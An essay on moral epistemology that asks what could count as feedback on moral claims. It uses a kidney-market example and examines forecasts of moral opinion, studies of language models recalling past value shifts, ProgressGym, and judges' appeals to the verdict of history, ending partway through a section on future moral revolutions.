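# Substitute feedback for moral claims: forecasts, markets, long reflection and hindsight

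## What would count as feedback on a moral claim?

A normative claim is a claim about what is right, wrong, good or bad, or what somebody ought to do. People often revise such claims, but they rarely discover that one was mistaken the way a cook discovers too much salt, by tasting. Moral epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with how anyone could know that a moral claim is true, has to account for this difference. Philosophers, economists and legal scholars have proposed several substitutes for the missing check, each based on something observable, such as a later opinion or a market price. Knowing what feedback does for people who get plenty of it, such as weather forecasters, helps in judging these proposals.

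### A forecast and its score

On Monday evening a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance for Tuesday. Tuesday comes, and it rains or it doesn't. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gave meteorologists a way to turn that pair of facts into a grade. Write 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, take the gap between the outcome and the stated probability, and square it. If it rains, the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If Tuesday stays dry, it scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the penalty for announcing certainty and being wrong. (Brier's original version also adds the squared gap for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives figures twice as large.)

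Brier worried that a scoring system might lead forecasters to announce something other than what they believed. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome prevents this, because a forecaster's expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when she announces the probability she believes. If she thinks the chance of rain is 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 100% instead, it is 0.30, and if she says 50%, it is 0.25.

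One dry Tuesday is little evidence against her, since a 70% forecast allows for three dry days in ten. The score becomes informative over many forecasts. Brier worked through ten real ones, in which it rained three times. They scored 0.19 on the original doubled scale, where a forecaster who gave rain a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.42. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, the stated probabilities were too high. Rain fell on only about half of the occasions when the forecasters had given it a chance of 80% or more. A forecaster who sees those results knows to lower her probabilities.

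She has received a feedback signal, which is an observation, made after a judgment, that tends to differ depending on whether the judgment was correct. The rain is the forecast's resolution, the event or verdict that settles a forecast or bet and, if money is at stake, determines who gets paid.

This works because anyone can go outside and see whether it is raining. The forecast also doesn't affect the rain, so a forecaster can't improve her score by being persuasive. And two forecasters who argue on Monday over whether the chance of rain is 70% or 20% will agree on Tuesday about whether the street is wet. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked the Princeton philosopher how anyone could identify a moral expert, and her answer relied on this kind of agreement. You can test a weather app without consulting a second app or knowing any meteorology.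 You can judge a cobbler by the shoes, whatever theory of shoemaking the cobbler holds.

### A legal market in kidneys

Much of the argument over whether a legal market in kidneys is wrong concerns facts, and the factual parts get feedback.

Supporters of a kidney market expect that paying donors would save people who now die waiting. According to Lentine, Smith and colleagues in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, US transplant centers had 143,982 adult candidates on their kidney lists in 2024, including some people registered at more than one center, and surgeons performed 27,660 transplants. That year, 3,743 candidates left the list because they died and 4,901 because they had become too sick for the operation. If a country legalized payment, a prediction that deaths on its list would halve within five years would be as easy to score as a forecast of rain. Showing that the law caused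 the fall would be harder, and would require something like a comparison with a similar country that kept its ban.

Opponents expect sellers to be harmed, and researchers can measure that too. *Ending the organ trade* summarizes surveys and interviews which find that sellers are typically poor, seldom receive the full sum promised, and often report worse health and no better finances afterwards. *Why do people sell their kidneys?*, a synthesis of interview studies, describes people who sold a kidney to escape debt and then fell further into it, partly because poor health kept them from earning. These are mostly sellers' own reports, with no comparison group. *Doctor can I buy a new kidney?* compares sellers with other living donors in the same country and reports, from a scant literature, that sellers faced greater clinical risks.

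But losing a kidney need not ruin a person's health. *Long-term prognosis after kidney donation* compared 761 living donors with 1,522 matched people who had not donated. After a median of eight years, the donors' kidney function was about a third lower, but kidney failure and death were no more common among them. So the sellers' bad results may owe more to poverty and missing aftercare than to the surgery. This evidence can't show whether sellers in a legal market with guaranteed aftercare would do as well as these donors, but a well-run trial could.

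Suppose the trial goes as well as the market's supporters could wish. The waiting list shrinks, and sellers get their money and stay healthy. Someone may still hold that a person's organs should not be for sale, or that a society does wrong when its poor supply body parts to its rich. If the trial goes badly, someone may still hold that adults are entitled to make a risky bargain with their own bodies. No further measurement of waiting lists or creatinine levels bears on these disagreements. They are the moral remainder of the claim, meaning what is left when both sides accept all the facts.

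In practice, the factual and moral parts of a claim are hard to separate. In *Is It Ethical for Patients with Renal Disease to Purchase Kidneys*, Scheper-Hughes describes Michael Friedlaender, a transplant specialist in Jerusalem who was at first sure that organ trading was wrong and would lead to terrible crimes. Then 300 of his patients went abroad for illegal transplants from paid donors. A few fell seriously ill and one died, but most did as well as or better than patients who received a kidney from a dead donor at home. Friedlaender came to support regulated sales. Scheper-Hughes, who knew of the same outcomes, calls the division of the world into organ buyers and sellers a tragedy. The outcomes corrected a medical expectation, but they changed Friedlaender's moral view only because of the weight he gave patients' results in deciding what was right, and Scheper-Hughes weighed those results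 differently.

The remainder is perhaps a smaller part of a typical moral dispute than it seems. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), from the newsletter Philosophical Multicore, offers the optimistic guess that discovering facts could eventually eliminate almost all moral disagreements. One foundational claim that would still be disputed is that only experiences can be good or bad. Many people reject it, and the newsletter's author sees no way to settle it. The claim matters to the kidney dispute because a market that leaves everyone happier and healthier is hard to fault if only experiences count, but may still be wrong if other things count too.

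### Which conditions fail

Two visitors to a clinic that buys kidneys can see the same scar, payment and expression on a seller's face, yet disagree about whether anything wrong has happened. The wrongness of a kidney market therefore has no observable outcome of its own.

Someone could propose an outcome as a test of a moral claim, but people would not agree on the test. If the claim is that organ sales should be legal and the test is the length of the transplant waiting list, people who object to selling organs as such will reject the test for the same reason they reject the market. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) quotes McGrath's earlier statement of the problem, which is that for moral experts we have no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy". Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, give different answers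 to moral questions, and McGrath thinks we would have to use our own moral judgment to decide which of them is more reliable.

Independence is more complicated. If the market is wrong whatever anyone thinks, no forecast can change that. But the things people might observe instead are mostly human opinions, and a forecast of opinion, unlike a forecast of rain, can change what it predicts. Danaher's *Axiological Futurism*, which proposes the systematic study of how values may change, considers the objection that such predictions can fulfill or defeat themselves. For example, people who like the idea of a society without privacy can cite a prediction that it is coming as a reason to loosen privacy law, which brings it closer. Danaher grants that this is to some extent unavoidable.

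McGrath allows that ethics gets some feedback, though less than weather forecasting does. Many people think that societies with immoral policies tend to fare worse, which would make unrest, for instance, some evidence of injustice. McGrath's view seems right, but such weak evidence needs a lot of interpretation. Crowds have also protested against reforms that most people now consider just, and telling the two kinds of unrest apart takes further moral judgment.

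Sherman finds stronger evidence in facts about the people making the judgment. Abolitionists had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting their opponents' moral views. They had no independent check showing that financial interest corrupts moral judgment in particular, but they had ample evidence that it corrupts judgment elsewhere. For the same reason, a broker's enthusiasm for kidney sales deserves less weight. This kind of evidence can lower our trust in one side of a dispute, but it doesn't establish that the other side is right, since people with nothing to gain can still be wrong.

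The lack of a check may also explain why long practice in ethics doesn't obviously produce skill. Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status of Philosophical Expertise*, sets out an argument by the philosopher Steve Clarke. Clarke observes that professionals who have acquired accurate intuitions have had clear, reliable and timely feedback, and he infers that expert philosophical intuitions are inaccurate. An experiment described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* lends the worry some support. It found that presenting moral scenarios in a positive or a negative framing swayed moral philosophers as well as laypeople. The effect was somewhat smaller among the philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues instead that philosophers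 do receive sufficient feedback on their intuitions. This is easy to believe for some faults, such as contradictions, which colleagues are quick to point out. But when a colleague objects to a philosopher's verdict on kidney sales itself, the objection is one more moral judgment, and neither of them can check it against an observable fact.

### Four substitutes

A proxy is something people can observe and use in place of what they want to know, as a parent uses a thermometer reading to decide whether a child is ill. Four proposals each offer a proxy for whether a moral claim is correct.

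One substitute is to forecast what other judges would conclude. Nobody can look up whether a kidney market is wrong, but a forecaster can estimate today how likely it is that most people will think so in 2076, and a poll that year can show whether they do. Danaher distinguishes how values will change from how they should change; this proposal treats what people will value as evidence about what they should value. A more ambitious version forecasts the conclusions of idealized judges, who are imagined people, or improved versions of real ones, with full information, clear reasoning and ample time.

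In futarchy, a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, voters choose a measure of welfare, which might combine years of healthy life with the incomes of the poorest households. Traders then use prediction markets, where they buy and sell contracts whose payout depends on a later outcome, so that prices act as forecasts. One market would forecast the welfare measure if the country legalizes kidney sales, and another would forecast it if the country keeps the ban. The government adopts the policy with the higher forecast, and trades in the other market are cancelled.

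Another approach is to track survival under reflection, meaning whether people still accept a view after they have had time to consider objections and new information. A few hundred citizens might spend a year on the kidney question, hearing from former sellers, dialysis patients and philosophers on both sides, while researchers record which opinions they keep and which they abandon.

The remaining proposal is to use hindsight endorsement, which is approval of a decision, or of a change of view, by people who have lived with the results. For example, a country might legalize the market, and ten years later somebody might ask the sellers, the recipients and the voters whether they are glad it did.

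### Choosing the judges

Suppose you put the kidney question to a panel of wise people. You choose its members because their opinions on moral matters, including organ sales, strike you as sound. If the panel then says you were right about kidneys, you have learned very little, because you chose people who agreed with you. The check is circular, since only someone who already accepts moral judgments of the kind in question can build it or has reason to trust it. Pierson raised the problem with McGrath by comparing morality with finding one's way. Someone with a terrible sense of direction can still identify a good navigator by noticing who arrives, but someone with terrible moral judgment will tend to pick advisers who share it.

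What we could learn from a panel's verdict also depends on what moral truth is. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* defines moral realism as the view that moral facts exist independently of anyone's beliefs, preferences or reasoning. This view leaves what *Ethics how hard can it be* (2025) calls a substantive gap between thought and reality, so even a unanimous panel of ideal judges could in principle be mistaken about the kidney market. On a rival view, moral truth consists in what suitable judges would conclude. Their verdict could not be mistaken if they reached it correctly, but someone would still have to say which judges are suitable.

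## Can later moral opinion be forecast?

If a poll in 2076 could be evidence about whether kidney markets are wrong, a good forecast of that poll would give us some of that evidence now. How well anyone can predict what people will call right or wrong is a factual question, and it comes before the question of whether later opinion deserves any deference.

The simplest method is to extend the trend in past polls. It can be used only on questions that have been polled before, and it doesn't explain why opinion should keep moving the same way. Researchers in Sweden have proposed an explanation.

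### Arguments and the people they move

*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) bases its forecasts on moral argument theory, which holds that an opinion gains supporters if widely accepted kinds of argument favor it. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty carry weight with nearly everyone, while arguments about authority, loyalty and purity (that something is indecent, say, or disloyal to one's country) carry weight mainly with conservatives.

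Suppose that half of all liberals and half of all conservatives accept same-sex marriage. The case for it rests mostly on fairness and liberty, and the case against it mostly on purity and authority. Liberals who oppose it sometimes hear an argument from fairness and change their minds, while liberals who support it are seldom persuaded by the arguments from purity they hear, so liberal support rises. Conservatives find both kinds of argument equally persuasive and at first switch in both directions at the same rate. But once liberals have shifted, conservatives hear more arguments in favor than against, so their support also rises, though it stays behind that of liberals. Neither group has to adopt new principles. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) sets out a mathematical version of this theory, in which conservative support rises in proportion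 to the gap between the two groups.

Experiments on whether arguments work this way have had mixed results, but the most recent one fits the theory better. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people moral arguments on nine issues. Arguments about harm and fairness were generally more persuasive than others, especially among liberals.

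To find out which side the arguments favor, the researchers ask roughly 100 people a yes-or-no question, such as whether they support the death penalty for murder. Participants then see a list of generic arguments, such as that someone acts unfairly or that someone is denied their rights. They tick the ones that justify their own answer, then the ones they expect the other side to use. For each argument about harm, violence, fairness or liberty, the researchers take the share of participants who ticked it for an opinion and subtract the share who ticked it for the opposite opinion. The opinion's argument advantage is the average of these differences and ranges from −1 to 1.

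Kidney sales can illustrate the calculation, using invented figures and a list with only one argument each about harm, fairness and liberty. For harm, 45% of participants might tick the argument as supporting a legal market (patients die waiting) and 55% as supporting a ban (sellers get hurt), a difference of −0.10. For fairness, the split might be 20% for the market and 60% for the ban, a difference of −0.40. For liberty, it might be 80% and 10%, a difference of 0.70. The average is about 0.07, so neither side has much of an advantage, because both have strong arguments of the widely accepted kinds.

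People who hold an opinion and people who reject it give it nearly the same score, as do men and women, and young and old people. Such agreement is rare for measurements in a moral dispute. But the score measures how people argue, so it doesn't show which of them is right.

### From arguments to percentages

Support for an opinion can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so the forecasting model works with log odds. If y is the share of people who hold the opinion, then

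logit(y) = ln(y / (1 − y)).

An evenly divided public has a logit of 0. A logit of 1 corresponds to 73% support and a logit of 2 to 88%, so the same movement in logits changes many minds when the public is split and few when it is nearly unanimous. The model then adds a constant drift, c, at every step of time:

logit(y_t) = logit(y_t−1) + c + random error.

Someone who extrapolates trends estimates c for each opinion from past polls on that opinion. Strimling and colleagues calculate it from the argument advantage, AA:

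c = α + β·AA.

α and β are estimated by a linear fit across many opinions, using each opinion's past drift and its argument advantage. With data up to 2018, α was 0.00 and β was 0.24. Because α is zero, the predicted direction of each opinion depends only on the survey of arguments, and past polls affect only the general speed. The method therefore works even for an issue that has never been polled.

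For kidney sales, an argument advantage of 0.07 gives a drift of about 0.016. If 40% of the public supports a legal market now, 40.4% will support it one step later. With an argument advantage of 0.5, support would have risen to 42.9%.

The article doesn't specify whether a step is one year or one two-year round of the survey, so it is safer to base a longer projection on the 2025 study, which gives rates per decade. In that study, the opinion that homosexuality is justifiable has an argument advantage of 0.57, and support for it across 92 countries rose by about 0.65 logits per decade. In a country where 40% of people hold that opinion, the logit is −0.41. At that rate of increase, the logit after ten years would be −0.41 + 0.65 = 0.24, or 56% support. Support would reach 71% after twenty years and 82% after thirty.

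### Scoring the forecasts

American adults have answered moral and political questions in the General Social Survey since 1972, every two years in recent decades. Strimling and colleagues first predicted how popular 63 opinions would be in the 2018 survey, using only data available in an earlier year. They scored each method by the average squared gap between predicted and actual popularity, in percentage points, much as Brier scored rain forecasts.

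| Forecast of 2018 made from | Argument advantage | Past trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |
| 2012 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
| 2014 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| 2016 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |

The square roots of these figures give the typical error in points. Over eight years, it was 6.7 for a forecast of no change, 5.3 for the extended trend, and 4.5 for the theory. The theory therefore improved the forecasts, and it did so more over eight years than over two. Strimling and colleagues had expected this because they think the effects of political events fade while those of good arguments accumulate.

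But these were not real forecasts, because the researchers already had the 2018 results and participants had rated the arguments years after 2010. If Americans learned to associate gay marriage with fairness through a decade of debate, the argument advantage is partly a product of the change it is supposed to predict. According to the 2025 study itself, nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

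In a better test, the researchers published predictions for 102 opinions before the next survey's data came out. They also published the rule that the theory would succeed if it came closer to the results than a forecast of no change. The pandemic had already disrupted that survey, so instead of interviewing people in person in 2020, the survey organization wrote to them and asked them to answer online between December 2020 and May 2021. The researchers enlarged their predicted changes by half to cover three years instead of two. Only 17% of people responded, compared with 60% in 2018, so some apparent changes of opinion may reflect differences in who answered.

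The new survey included 60 of the 102 opinions. The theory's error was 29.7, compared with 32.7 for a forecast of no change, so it passed. But its typical miss was about 5.5 points, only slightly smaller than the 5.7 for no change, and extending past trends gave the same error as the theory. Opinion on spanking children moved by more than 11 points, of which the theory predicted about two.

It got the direction right for 68% of the items, compared with 60% for trends. That is better than chance, but always guessing "more liberal" might also have done well, because American opinion has moved in a liberal direction on many moral issues for decades. The researchers did not report that comparison. The 60 items also overlap, since several ask about abortion or free speech in slightly different ways, so they amount to rather fewer than 60 separate tests.

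Two political shocks account for some of the worst misses. The murder of George Floyd in 2020 set off nationwide protests that changed opinions about the police and racial discrimination, and a mob attacked the US Capitol while the survey was under way. On free speech for people who advocate military rule, the theory's error was 161, against 128 for no change. When Strimling and colleagues left out 14 items connected with these events, the theory's error fell to 15.7, against 18.3 for trends and 21.3 for no change, and it got 76% of the directions right. But they chose those items after the events, so a forecaster in 2018 could not have known which to leave out. There will also be shocks before 2076.

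The published predictions extend to 2030, and anyone could score them again using the data the General Social Survey has since collected for 2022 and 2024. Nobody seems to have published such a score. A Swedish-language policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies, where Strimling works, recommends the method to legislators and marketers and cites only the 2021 results.

### A trend that turned

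Same-sex relations had been among the theory's successes. In the 2021 test, its error on homosexuality was 3.7, compared with 14.9 for a forecast of no change. Other forecasters were also confident about this issue. Downey (2023), who analyzes the General Social Survey in a book on statistics, predicted that the survey's next reading of acceptance would be "substantially higher". Downey reasoned that younger people who don't mind are replacing people who disapprove as they die, and that this trend would reverse only if something convinced the young that they had been mistaken.

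Three years later, Downey (2026) reported in *Sexual morality* that opposition to same-sex relations had risen a little since 2020. Gallup's *Trends in U.S. Adults' Acceptance of Moral and Values Behaviors* shows a clearer drop in acceptance. In 2022, 71% of Americans called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, but only 64% did in each of the next three years. Acceptance of divorce, sex between unmarried people and gambling also leveled off or slipped. Gallup thinks it is too early to know whether this is a pause or a lasting turn.

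Downey's analysis helps explain why such turns are hard to foresee. It splits each trend into a cohort effect, the difference between people born in different years, and a period effect, a change that affects people of all ages at about the same time. Cohort effects are fairly predictable because most of the people who will answer a survey in ten years are already adults. Cohort effects explain most of the change in opinion about premarital sex. In opinion about same-sex relations, the period effect is also large, and it is the part that has reversed.

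The earlier history of the same question is also hard to explain with moral argument theory. Opposition to same-sex relations stayed high and nearly flat from 1972 to 1990, then fell by almost 50 points in thirty years. People could already have argued from fairness and liberty in 1975, so if those arguments have a constant effect, opinion should have been moving all along. Perhaps the politics of the 1980s held it back, or perhaps few people had yet heard the arguments. Either way, a forecaster in 1990 who extended the existing trend would have missed a change whose speed Downey calls astonishing.

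### Ninety-four societies

The theory may do better at predicting the general pattern across countries, where local shocks partly cancel out. For the 2025 study, Strimling and colleagues collected repeated surveys on 33 moral issues from 94 societies and asked people in Greece and the United States to rate the arguments. The two countries' ratings were almost identical.

Argument advantage correlated with how fast and in which direction opinion changed. The researchers registered two tests in advance. In one, covering ten issues, the correlation was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. In the other, covering 15 issues from a different survey program, it was 0.54, but the true figure could be anywhere from close to zero to above 0.8. Across all 33 issues it was 0.63, which means argument advantage accounts for about 40% of the variation in how opinion changed.

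The researchers discuss one conspicuous wrong prediction. Arguments about fairness and harm favor giving legal immigrants the same rights as citizens, but support for this fell. They suggest that the number of migrants grew and people began to worry about the consequences, which the theory doesn't account for because it assumes that the facts don't change. A smaller wrong prediction in their results concerns parents beating their children. The arguments count against it, but acceptance rose slightly in the 35 countries with data.

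It is also unclear whether arguments cause the pattern. Arguments from authority, loyalty and purity predict change almost as well as the others, but in the opposite direction, with a correlation of −0.65. The researchers take this as support, but it would also appear if growing prosperity were weakening religion and deference to authority, whatever arguments people exchanged. This matters for forecasting because a drift caused by growing prosperity could stop or reverse if that growth did.

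These correlations describe changes that have already happened, but another finding bears more directly on prediction. Across the 25 issues with enough data, change in an earlier period correlated at 0.66 with change in a later one. This suggests that worldwide opinion on an issue tends to keep moving in the same direction.

### Experts and language models

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), the Forecasting Collaborative, a large group of social scientists, tested whether experts on society could forecast change better than simply extending past trends. It gave teams of researchers past data on ideological preferences, political polarization, life satisfaction, the mood of social media posts, and racial and gender bias in the United States. In the first round, 86 teams submitted monthly forecasts for the year from May 2020. Six months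 later, existing teams could revise their forecasts and new teams could join, and 120 teams took part.

On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical models, such as the historical average or a straight-line trend. They were also no more accurate than the pooled guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the topic, relied on past data and kept their models simple.

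Only some of these topics are moral, and the forecasts covered only one year. Most opinions barely move in a year, so experts had little change to predict and plenty of noise that could throw off their forecasts. In the 2018 exercise, too, the theory and the extended trend were practically tied when the forecast covered only two years. The tournament is good evidence against trusting experts about next year, but weaker evidence about whether a theory could beat an extended trend over twenty years.

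Language models are trained on far more text about the world's cultures than any team of experts has read. Two recent studies tested whether such models can accurately describe how values have already changed, which is easier than forecasting.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how people in 40 countries would have answered ten survey questions in particular years between about 1999 and 2023. They placed the answers on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Then they compared the path each model gave for a country over time with the country's path in the World Values Survey, which has tracked values around the world for decades.

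The models moved between 83% and 92% of countries in a direction within 90 degrees of the real one. But nearly every country had moved toward secular values and self-expression, so a model could score well by moving them all that way. In the ten countries with a clear direction of change, the models reproduced only 45% to 68% of the distance. In four countries where values had hardly changed, the models showed movement that had not happened.

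The models had the most trouble with reversals. Values in six countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, had sharply reversed direction. Each of the four models had a chance to reproduce all six reversals, but together they reproduced only four out of a possible 24. Claude got the timing of Zimbabwe's reversal right, but the shift it predicted was only 19% as large as the real one.

Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoCulture*, reached a similar result with individual questions. They assembled 10,360 pairs of survey results, each giving one country's answers to one question in an earlier and a later year, and asked six models to predict the percentages for both years. If a model's predictions tracked the change in opinion, each should have been closer to the real result for its own year than to the result for the other year. Among pairs where opinion had moved noticeably,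 both predictions met this test in only 9% to 15%, and in at least 80% both were closer to the same year's result. When opinion had changed a lot, the models usually got the direction right but underestimated the size of the change. They were much better on family life than on democracy and inequality, where they got the direction of large changes right only about half the time.

Both studies tested memory, and a model that recalls the past badly could in principle still reason well about the future. But the errors follow a pattern that would also make forecasts worse. By default, the models describe a smooth, partial modernization. Asked a few years ago about American attitudes to homosexuality, they would probably have predicted that acceptance would keep rising.

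### Nine centuries of text

An earlier project, *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), went much further back than any opinion poll. It aimed to help AI systems learn how moral views change, so that they would not entrench present views. The team gathered 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022, nearly all of it in English, and used each century's writings to train two versions of the language model Llama 3 to stand in for the people of that century. They converted each model's answers to 5,104 questions into 19 numbers describing its moral outlook, so that they could calculate how similar two outlooks were.

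The project set three tasks for AI training methods. In the first, a model had to keep up with values as they changed from century to century. In the second, it had to anticipate the values of later centuries. In the third, the model and simulated humans influenced each other through the model's answers and the humans' responses, and the score depended on the humans' final values.

Qiu and colleagues tried two families of methods on these tasks. One retrained the model on each new century's preferences. The other extrapolated from recent centuries and trained the model on the preferences predicted to come next. Retraining had the best score on the anticipation task, 31.7, while the best extrapolating method scored 31.3. With a different training technique, extrapolation scored 29.5 and retraining 23.3. On the third task, extrapolation scored 39.0 and retraining 38.6. Qiu and colleagues call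 these results exploratory, and the differences are too small and inconsistent to show that extrapolating moral change over centuries works.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the stand-ins had only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Each stand-in had started as Llama 3, so even the 13th-century model had been trained on modern text first.

The scoring in the second and third tasks favors later centuries. The formula goes through the centuries one at a time and, for each, adds the model's closest match to that century or any later one. Similarity to the 21st century can therefore count at every step of the sum, while similarity to the 13th counts only at the first. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as neutral about values because they don't say in advance which way morality should move, but they define closeness to later centuries as "progress". If a society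 had grown steadily crueler for nine hundred years, a system that anticipated the cruelty would have scored highly.

### Fifty years ahead

The longest real forecast in this work covered three years and the longest retrospective one covered eight, while a poll on kidney markets in 2076 is fifty years away.

A small error in drift becomes a large error in the forecast over that distance. Suppose 40% of people now support a legal market. Support will be 64% in 2076 if it rises by 0.2 logits per decade, and 20% if it falls at the same rate. Rates of this size are common among the 33 issues in the worldwide study, and the theory's error on immigrants' rights was about as large as the gap between these two rates. An error of that size could therefore make a forecaster wrong about which side will have the majority in 2076.

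Strimling and colleagues would reply that their predictions should do better over longer periods, because shocks fade while arguments continue to influence opinion. The results for 2018 give that some support. But over fifty years, the facts that make an argument persuasive can change. If surgeons can transplant pig kidneys or artificial ones by 2060, nobody will die for lack of a human seller, and one of the main arguments for allowing organ sales will be gone. People in 2076 may then condemn organ sales almost unanimously, without ever having faced the choice that makes the question hard today.

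Someone who predicts the moral opinion of 2076 also has to wait fifty years for feedback, and will probably not live to see it, whereas a weather forecaster gets feedback every day. Researchers might avoid the wait by testing forecasts of past opinion, for instance by asking a model trained only on texts from before 1900 what people would think in 1950.

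## If we knew what later people will think, should we defer to them?

Suppose you have the results of the 2076 poll on kidney markets and no doubt that they are genuine. Two thirds of the people alive then think that buying a kidney is wrong, whereas you have thought it acceptable. You no longer need to predict what later people will think, but you still have to decide whether their opinion gives you any reason to change your mind.

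### What were people thinking?

In a 2010 newspaper article, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah listed practices that respectable people once approved of, including wife-beating, plantation slavery and hanging people for homosexuality. He expects our descendants to be just as baffled by some of our own practices. *What will future generations condemn us for?* (Green, 2010) quotes three signs he proposes for identifying them. First, people have already heard the arguments against the practice. Second, its defenders mostly appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral arguments. Third, they avoid learning facts that might trouble them, as people who ate slave-grown sugar avoided thinking about where it came from. Based on these signs, Appiah nominates prisons, industrial meat production, the way we put old people in institutions, and damage to the environment.

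Appiah's signs don't settle the kidney question, because they can appear on both sides. A patient who flies abroad for a paid transplant may say it was necessary and prefer not to know how the seller is doing. A defender of the ban may appeal to tradition and may never have looked up how many people died on the waiting list last year. It is also hard to tell how well the signs predict later condemnation, because Appiah illustrates them with a practice we already condemn. Taxation shows some of the signs too, since the arguments against it are centuries old and its defenders often call it necessary.

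In *Future-proof ethics*, Karnofsky (2022) turns Appiah's question into a practical goal. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wants to make decisions that will "look better, with hindsight after a great deal of moral progress" than the ones our peers have trained us to make. The progress can be society's or a person's own. Some readers will care about what future generations find abhorrent, and others about what they themselves would approve of after more thinking and learning.

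Karnofsky asks what distorts moral intuitions, rather than extrapolating from polls. He names self-interest, fashion, disgust at people who are different, and situations too complicated for intuition to handle. His remedy is to pick a few principles that seem unlikely to be distorted in these ways and derive everything else from them. One is "thin utilitarianism", which requires a consistent scale for comparing any two benefits or harms, so that enough small benefits can outweigh any large harm. The other is sentientism, the view that anyone capable of pleasure and suffering counts, including animals. He finds some of the results uncomfortable and in practice compromises with common sense.

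He cites Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, as evidence that such principles keep people ahead of their time. Before his death in 1832, Bentham called for the abolition of slavery, equal rights for women and an end to the punishment of homosexual acts. This is impressive, but Bentham may be famous partly because so many of his causes succeeded. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge who was also a utilitarian, attacked John Stuart Mill's case for the equality of women in a book that few people now read. Besides, Bentham's opinions count as successes only for someone who agrees with them.

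### What later people would have that we lack

People in 2076 will know more than we do. If a country legalizes kidney sales next year, they will have half a century of records on what happened to the sellers. They will have heard objections and replies that nobody has thought of yet. Most will have no stake in a decision made fifty years earlier, so Sherman's worry that money distorts moral judgment would not apply to them.

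Much of this advantage is factual, though, and a well-run trial could supply some of the facts sooner. The advantage extends to moral questions only if seeing consequences and hearing arguments also improves people's sense of what matters, which is plausible. Abolitionists published detailed drawings of slave ships because they thought people who saw the conditions below deck would find slavery harder to accept. But later people see only the consequences of the choices their predecessors made. If every country keeps its ban, people in 2076 will not have seen a legal market and will judge one on roughly the evidence we have now.

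### Judges who fear the verdict of history

The most detailed argument for acting on later people's moral views comes from law. Rice (2023), in *Judicial Moral Prophecy*, argues that American judges should consider and heed the moral revulsion of future generations. Judges already condemn some past rulings as shameful, including *Dred Scott* (1857), which held that Black Americans could not be citizens, and *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which upheld racial segregation. Yet Rice cites one scholar who considers the constitutional claims in *Dred Scott* mainstream for their time, and another who denies that *Plessy* is a model of bad legal reasoning. By contrast, lawyers now revere *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools, though many critics ridiculed its reasoning at the time. Over time, people remember what a ruling did but not how well the judges argued.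 Rice concludes that a judge who attends only to legal craft risks setting precedents that later courts will have to disown and that will harm many people in the meantime.

Justice Harlan predicted in his *Plessy* dissent that the decision would prove as pernicious as *Dred Scott*. Rice has found many people who imitated Harlan, including at least eight judges who warned between 2003 and 2014 that future generations would look back on bans on same-sex marriage with shame and disbelief.

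Some lawyers object that judges should not enforce the values of people who don't exist yet. The constitutional scholar John Hart Ely thought that governing people by their grandchildren's values was no better than governing them by their grandparents'. Rice replies that judges routinely appeal to society's values and predict the harm a ruling will do. Rice adds that judges who invoke the future have so far always given ordinary legal reasons as well.

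The objection that people predict whatever they already believe is harder to answer. In 2000 Justice Scalia, dissenting from a ruling that protected a method of abortion, predicted that history would rank the ruling with *Dred Scott*. He made Harlan's comparison with equal confidence, but on an issue that still divides Americans. A senator once said that Prohibition was as likely to be repealed as a hummingbird was to fly to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Rice cites these cases and concedes that politicians' claims about which causes history will favor divide almost perfectly along party lines. He answers that judges also make other kinds of predictions that fail, yet nobody thinks they should stop making them, and that two centuries of American moral failures give judges plenty to learn from.

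Rice also answers the question of which future generation should count, arguing that opinion on many things swings back and forth, but a society that has come to regard a practice as barbaric rarely revives it. Nobody campaigns to bring back burning at the stake, for example. This seems right about the United States, but the durability of a moral view is a poor sign that it is true. Europeans condemned homosexuality for centuries and executed people for it, so a judge in 1800 who looked for lasting condemnation would have found it in that case.

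Rice argues that judges should avoid outcomes their society will come to abhor. He leaves the question of what morality requires to other theorists, so his argument doesn't depend on later generations being right. A court can have good reasons to act this way, since it relies on public respect and lasting precedents. Someone trying to work out whether kidney sales are wrong doesn't share those reasons, so the poll matters to her only if it is evidence of whether they are wrong.

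### Eight responses to a coming revolution

Danaher and Hopster (2022), in *The normative significance of future moral revolutions*, identify eight ways to respond to the prospect that people will overturn today's morality, as they have overturned earlier ones. They don't defend any of the eight, but analyze how the responses vary with whether they concern belief or action, how certain the person is about the change, and what she assumes about ethics and the nature of moral truth.

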